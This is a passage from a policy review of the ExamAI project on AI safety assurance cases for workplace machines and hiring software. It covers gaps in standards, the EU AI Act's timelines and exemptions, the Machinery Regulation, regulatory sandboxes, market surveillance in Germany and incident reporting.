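The calculation works only if the engineers have described the scope correctly. A vehicle that stops for every obstacle needs few assumptions about its surroundings, but one that swerves has to predict how fast and in which direction people will move, and allow for anyone hidden behind a shelf. Adler and Klaes warn that engineers may not notice all the assumptions in such predictions.

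Safety standards also contain hidden assumptions. An auditor can check every document that a standard requires, but the standard does not explain why those documents together show that the machine is safe. This unstated reasoning can fail when machines change. In the car industry, ISO 26262 did not sufficiently cover functions that have to interpret a complex situation, and experts developed a separate document, ISO/PAS 21448, for hazards caused by the limits of such functions. Adler and Klaes want manufacturers to write the reasoning down so that an auditor can check it for gaps.

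Writing down the safety argument does not help with cases that nobody has thought of. Adler and Klaes mention open work yards, where a mobile robot may meet cyclists. If the engineers never considered cyclists, the robot may swerve exactly as specified and still hit one. Performance indicators, such as the number of near misses, could reveal the gap. By then, people in the yard would already have been in danger, which is a reason to start with a closed site and low speeds.

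Assumptions also get lost between companies. Adler and Klaes therefore propose modular assurance cases. The supplier of a component that detects people guarantees correct information on condition that the component receives a clear picture. The camera's supplier guarantees the picture under conditions of its own, and the manufacturer checks that each guarantee meets the next company's condition. The company that uses the vehicle has to meet some conditions itself. An infrared camera, for example, detects workers by their body heat, so the company may have to restrict what they wear. KAN describes machine-readable versions of such cases that manufacturers can build into a system's software, so that the system checks important assumptions while it runs.

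Suppliers may want to keep the inner part of their case secret. The manufacturer then sees the guarantee but cannot check the reasoning behind it. Adler and Klaes regard this conflict between trade secrets and safety as fundamental, and modular cases only partly solve it.

### Objections to assurance cases

Beining supports assurance cases, mainly because she sees no alternative that gives enough assurance for safety-critical uses, but she also describes their weaknesses. One is that experts had not agreed on what a case for AI should look like or when it is good enough. The project could offer the structure with two criteria. AMLAS, the best-known alternative, has generic procedures for structuring the argument, but KAN notes that it does not define "sufficiently safe". A follow-up project, LOPAAS, aimed to combine the approaches.

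Cost is a greater obstacle for small firms because they have fewer products over which to spread the cost of learning the assurance case method. Beining expects small firms to need new processes and training, and the machine builder, the AI supplier and the operator have to work closely together. Adler and Klaes reply that an assurance case is cost-efficient because the team can concentrate on what contributes to safety. They admit that a checklist requires less reasoning and can be faster and cheaper.

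The most serious objection to assurance cases is that a fluent argument can persuade an auditor who doesn't know the application well. Assurance cases are also so flexible that it is hard to set general criteria for judging them. Adler and Klaes would like different auditors always to reach the same verdict on the same case. They report that researchers have proposed ways to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, but that a review found no plausible justification for using any of them to decide which critical systems to deploy. They propose better guidance. This would help, but it cannot replace people with deep experience of both safety engineering and data science, who are extremely rare.

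More detailed standards would make auditing easier, but Beining fears that companies would then treat the assurance case as routine compliance work and stop thinking about their particular machine. In KAN's article, Adler and Kläs suggest that regulators prescribe only the most important claims at the top of the argument and leave the details open. Companies would then still have to think about their machine, but auditors would be left with the difficult judgement that a detailed standard was supposed to simplify.

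Finally, nobody can settle the safety of such a machine on the day it enters the market, because the engineers may have been too optimistic or the workplace may change. The project's assurance cases therefore include monitoring. Beining calls putting that monitoring into practice a challenge in itself, and recommends that policymakers provide more money and expertise for the authorities that would supervise it.

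### Safety cases since ExamAI

Interest later spread to the most capable general-purpose models. When *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) appeared, it was still largely unclear what a safety case for such a model would look like. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), this work dealt almost exclusively with large-scale risks from dangerous capabilities. It left major gaps where companies build a general-purpose model into a safety-critical product, such as a guided vehicle that takes spoken instructions through a language model.

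Monitoring has become central to newer methods. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-phase process for the US Department of Defense, in which a team prepares, establishes and maintains assurance. The system keeps its assured status only if the team keeps checking it, either at intervals or after particular events.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, which are relevant to Beining's complaint about the lack of a model. They demonstrate the templates on a government system for evaluating tenders, so their value for machines is less clear. They also point out that many applications now depend on an AI model that another company runs and can change without notice, so the owner cannot freeze the version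 that the auditors examined. If a supplier replaced the AI model in a guided vehicle, for example, the manufacturer's test results would apply to a model no longer in use. This problem hardly arose in ExamAI's use cases.

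## Proposals for standards, certification and oversight, and where they stand

A company that follows ExamAI's methods has to work out for itself why its system is fair or safe enough. Most companies would rather follow a technical standard, so the project surveyed the documents of nine standards bodies in July 2021. *AI at work*, the survey published by the German Informatics Society, found that existing standards gave manufacturers no clear instructions for using AI safely, lawfully or without discrimination, and did not describe testing in enough detail.

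Standards are voluntary, but some have legal weight. When the European Commission publishes one in the EU's Official Journal as a "harmonised standard", authorities presume that products built to that standard meet the legal requirements it covers. The list for machinery had 529 entries. In Germany, following a standard can also help a manufacturer in a dispute over liability. Without a suitable standard, manufacturers therefore lack the easiest way to show that their products are legal.

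### Gaps in the standards

For machines, the survey found that IEC 61508 did not consider the specifics of AI and was hardly consistent about it. One of its tables neither recommends nor advises against using AI to correct faults at the lowest safety level, while another part describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct them. A newer international report on trustworthy AI referred manufacturers back to conventional protection such as light barriers.

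The survey also covered where a revision should start. The machinery list contained 421 standards for particular types of machine, far too many to revise quickly. The 104 standards that each deal with one aspect of safety across many machines were a more realistic target. To change what counts as an acceptable risk, however, experts would have to start with IEC 61508 and its safety levels.

Very few standards covered personnel software. The most specific was DIN SPEC 91426, on video-based selection of applicants, which requires trained staff to check a product's input and output data for bias. A DIN SPEC needs only its authors' agreement, not the broad consensus required for a full standard. The survey recommended adding fairness, non-discrimination and data protection to the general standards for software testing, where every tester would come across them.

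Standards bodies have since finished many of the drafts on the survey's list.

| Subject | Document | In July 2021 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing AI in an organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | In preparation | Published in 2023 |
| Quality of AI systems | ISO/IEC 25059 | In preparation | Published in 2023 |
| Measuring how well a model classifies | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | In preparation | Published in 2022 |
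| Bias in AI systems | ISO/IEC TR 24027 | In committee | Published in 2021 |
| Functional safety and AI | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Proposed | Published in 2024 |

The two documents closest to ExamAI's concerns, one on bias and one on functional safety, are Technical Reports, which contain no binding requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations, not for their hiring software.

### The law and the draft AI Act

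Saarland University took part in ExamAI through its Institute for Legal Informatics. In 2021 no law dealt specifically with AI at work. Anti-discrimination, labour, data protection, contract and competition law each covered part of it. The Machinery Directive required that software faults in machines not lead to hazardous situations. It did not prohibit learned components, but Adler and Klaes point out that the standards for showing compliance assumed software that people had programmed in detail. A manufacturer could therefore hardly prove that a machine with a learned safety function was legal, even if the function prevented accidents.

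The Commission's draft AI Act was meant to change this. In December 2021 the project published a paper on the draft with three contributions, covering workers' rights, room for innovation and the lack of test methods for high-risk systems. The final Act, adopted in 2024, deals with the first two subjects. Employers must inform workers' representatives and the workers concerned before they use a high-risk system at work, and member states may keep or introduce rules that protect workers better. The Act also provides for supervised trials to support innovation. It leaves test methods to the standards bodies because a law cannot supply them.

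Krafft, Zweig and König's *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making* (2020), which the German Informatics Society lists among the project's papers, proposes a way to decide how strict the rules should be for each application. It starts from the position of the person being assessed, who usually cannot see how the system works or whether it treats people properly. It places each application in a risk matrix according to how much damage the application could do and how far people depend on its decision. The higher the risk, the more transparency and control it requires.

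The AI Act also grades duties by risk, but mainly through a list. Its Annex III names uses in eight areas, as a document from the Council of the EU explains, and lawmakers can revise the list as technology changes. A list is easier to apply than the matrix because a vendor can look up its product, but the matrix can make finer distinctions. If one small firm uses faulty software to screen CVs, applicants can try elsewhere, but if most employers in an industry use the same software, the fault may shut someone out of the whole profession. The Act classes the software as high-risk in both cases and gives its vendor the same duties.

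### Legal certainty

Beining, who was responsible for the project's policy recommendations in both fields, describes a vicious circle. Companies will not use safety-critical AI widely until they know how to bring it to market legally. But without wide use, nobody gains the experience that standards bodies need to write the rules. Breaking the circle was up to EU lawmakers, who have only partly done so.

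The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in products. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act less than a month before the first duties were due to start. The delay gives vendors time to wait for standards, but it also leaves applicants without the Act's protection for another sixteen months and penalises companies that prepared on time.

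The content of the rules for hiring is fairly clear. Annex III covers software that places targeted job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates, and software used to decide on promotion, dismissal or the allocation of tasks according to personal traits. This includes most of ExamAI's personnel use cases. A vendor can claim an exemption for minor preparatory tasks, but not if the software profiles people, which a program that ranks CVs almost always does. Employers will also have to tell applicants that they use such a system, which would partly provide the right to know that Germany's anti-discrimination commissioner has called for.

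One use that ExamAI studied is now partly illegal. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use a camera to detect frustration and predict who will resign, even if the system performs well in an audit.

The Act is weaker on independent checking. A vendor of hiring software does its own conformity assessment, without a notified body (an independent organisation designated for such assessments), so a product classed as high-risk may not have been examined by an outsider. Self-assessment avoids waiting for scarce examiners, but it creates the conflict of interest that Waltl and Becker describe.

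Machines are subject to stricter rules. The new Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, requires a notified body to assess some safety functions that rely on machine learning. The Commission's 2021 draft applied this requirement to AI safety functions in general, while the text adopted in 2023 applies it to functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a guided vehicle whose model the manufacturer trained once and then froze, although such a vehicle raises most of the problems that ExamAI described.

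The Omnibus also amends the Machinery Regulation. The negotiators agreed in May that the AI Act's high-risk rules would no longer apply directly to machinery and that the Commission could add equivalent requirements to machinery law. Manufacturers will then follow one set of rules instead of two, but they cannot know what those rules require until the Commission has written them.

### Standards for assurance cases

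ExamAI recommended that manufacturers justify the safety of learned components in an assurance case, and Beining wanted standards bodies to define when such a case is good enough. She suggested two kinds of standard. One would list the points every case must address. The other would set goals, such as demonstrating a certain error rate with a certain confidence, and describe acceptable ways to reach them. The second kind would be more useful to an auditor, who could compare a number with a limit, but it requires agreement on the limit. The standards survey called the idea of stating acceptable risk as a probability equally promising and controversial.

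Because standards take years to write, Beining proposes that small groups of experts first publish quick specifications, such as DIN SPECs, which committees can later develop into full standards. She still wants broad participation wherever safety is at stake, which a small group cannot provide. Governments would have to pay for some of this participation, because small firms cannot afford to send staff to committees and universities gain little from taking part.

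Standardisation has advanced slowly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses how to use AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. International committees have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set them. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards on ten subjects under the AI Act, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Assurance cases are not among the ten, so a manufacturer could follow all the resulting standards without writing down why its evidence shows that its system is safe.

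CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline and then adopted special measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes progress on key standards as slow and warns that the Act could be applied inconsistently across the EU. The Commission's main argument for postponing the high-risk duties was that the standards were missing.

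Certification depends on the same criteria. Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Kutz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed eight experts on industrial uses of AI about what companies needed, for *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*. The experts wanted a transparent process that companies could manage, with a clear role for each authority and no brake on innovation. Eight interviews cannot represent industry as a whole, but the experts' wishes are in tension with ExamAI's approach, because an assurance case for one vehicle in one hall is hard to turn into a routine procedure with a predictable price.

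### Spaces for supervised trials

A company that writes the first assurance case for a new kind of machine takes a considerable risk, because it needs money and specialists and may still find that it cannot show the machine to be safe. Beining therefore asked public funders to support trials in real workplaces. Government-funded AI projects had mostly studied economic potential and new methods, although no safety-critical product can reach the market without a safety argument. She wanted researchers, manufacturers, safety experts, certifiers, employers and unions to work out together how to make a particular application safe.

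The AI Act contains something similar. Each member state must set up at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or with others, in which companies develop and test new AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. Beining had noted this provision in the Commission's draft, so the Act did not take the idea from her brief. In *Digitalgespräch 71*, a podcast by the Hessian research centre ZEVEDI, the legal scholar Johannes Buchheim describes the Act's requirements as partly a shot in the dark, because lawmakers did not yet know the dangers, and sandboxes as a way to correct the aim afterwards.

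In May 2025, before the first sandbox opened, the Bundesnetzagentur (Germany's federal regulator for telecommunications, energy, post and railways), the federal data protection commissioner and Hesse's digital ministry began a seven-month sandbox simulation with two companies developing medical devices. ZEVEDI's final report, *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor* (2026), shows how difficult a real trial is to arrange. No technical trial took place, because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could use with legal certainty. The participants spent most of their time on how the AI Act, medical device law and data protection law fit together. Each company received a report with recommendations, and the Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) presents a roadmap for meeting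 the AI Act and the medical device rules together.

ZEVEDI advises the authorities to check that usable data exist before they admit a project to a sandbox, and to choose products that are advanced enough to test but that the company can still change. They should also prefer legal questions that many companies share and that an ordinary law firm could not easily answer. Otherwise a sandbox amounts to free consulting for a few firms, which could distort competition. The companies mainly expected advice, but the authorities may only point out requirements and cannot give legal advice in the strict sense.

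The pilot therefore did little for Beining's purpose. It produced no test results and no experience with factory machines or hiring software, and no union was among the supporting bodies that ZEVEDI names. It did train the authorities, which fits the argument in the appliedAI Institute's *Wie können KI-Reallabore ihr Potenzial in der KI-Verordnung entfalten?* that sandboxes are valuable as a means of learning and that it is a mistake to see them as a shortcut to compliance. In a statement to the Bundestag in March, Fetic (2026) called on Germany to design its sandboxes ambitiously. For ExamAI's field, that would mean admitting a cobot or a guided vehicle together with a plant where it can run.

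### Training for developers and auditors

Assurance cases require people who understand both machine learning and functional safety. Beining observes that machine learning specialists often know too little about functional safety, and that the two professions do not work together enough, even in standards committees. She asks companies to train their developers, functional safety committees to admit more AI experts, and market surveillance authorities to learn how assurance cases work. She also wants public money for test tools, because private firms are reluctant to develop them while nobody knows what the rules will require.

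Training has few drawbacks besides its cost, but courses are probably not enough. Auditors learn to recognise a weak argument mainly by examining many real assurance cases, which companies usually keep secret. Beining would like companies to open some cases to researchers, but they have little reason to do so, since a case contains business secrets and a published weakness could help a claimant in court.

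The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, and notified bodies to employ competent examiners. These duties are general, and neither amounts to the joint training in AI and safety that Beining had in mind. In 2026, support for smaller organisations was still among Fetic's demands to the Bundestag.

### Better-equipped market surveillance

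Market surveillance authorities check products already on sale, so they could discover that the assumptions in an assurance case no longer hold. Beining cites the Commission's view that these authorities lacked the staff, expertise and equipment to examine AI. The Commission left the member states to provide these resources, and estimated that the authorities would need only 1 to 25 additional full-time posts.

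Germany was late in naming an authority for the AI Act. The deadline was 2 August 2025, according to the government's bill in the Deutscher Bundestag, but the law was not published until 28 July 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). Since 29 July the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) has been Germany's market surveillance authority, contact point and complaints office for the Act. Other member states were also slow to name their authorities, and the process was still unfinished according to a 2026 document from the Council of the EU.

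The Bundesgesetzblatt's *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible wherever the law does not assign the task to another body. A central authority can bring rare AI specialists together, and rejected applicants know where to complain. But the Bundesnetzagentur has no tradition of inspecting factories, which is the work of authorities in the German states. To address this, the amendments in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/6407* extend the work of the agency's coordination centre to the machinery authorities and create a federal-state committee on AI. This agrees with Beining's demand for more expertise in market surveillance, but whether the arrangement works will depend on the number of qualified inspectors.

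For now the new authority can do little about unfair hiring software. It can act against prohibited practices such as emotion recognition, but vendors of hiring software do not have to meet the requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight until December 2027.

### Sharing incidents

Beining proposes that companies publish safety incidents and exchange good practice, with public bodies providing the structure. Without such an exchange, a manufacturer that learns of a near miss with its guided vehicle can correct its own assurance case, but a competitor with the same wrong assumption learns nothing. She models this on cybersecurity, where firms already share information on attacks through organisations such as Germany's Alliance for Cyber Security. The comparison is imperfect because the victims of an attack share an enemy, while a manufacturer that reports a robot accident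 may be admitting its own fault. A confidential exchange, or one that removes company names, would make reporting easier but would give workers and the public less information.

The Commission's draft required companies to report only to the authorities, which Beining considered too narrow. The final Act keeps this approach and does not require companies to warn one another. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days. A serious incident can be an injury or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by hiring software can count.

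Public collections fill part of the gap. Kutz and colleagues use the AI Incident Database, which gathers publicly known cases of harm and near-harm, and find physical harm in more than 15% of its incidents. The database misses cases that never become public. A cobot that stops a centimetre from someone's eye probably won't make the news as a crash on a public road does, but manufacturers most need to know about such near misses.
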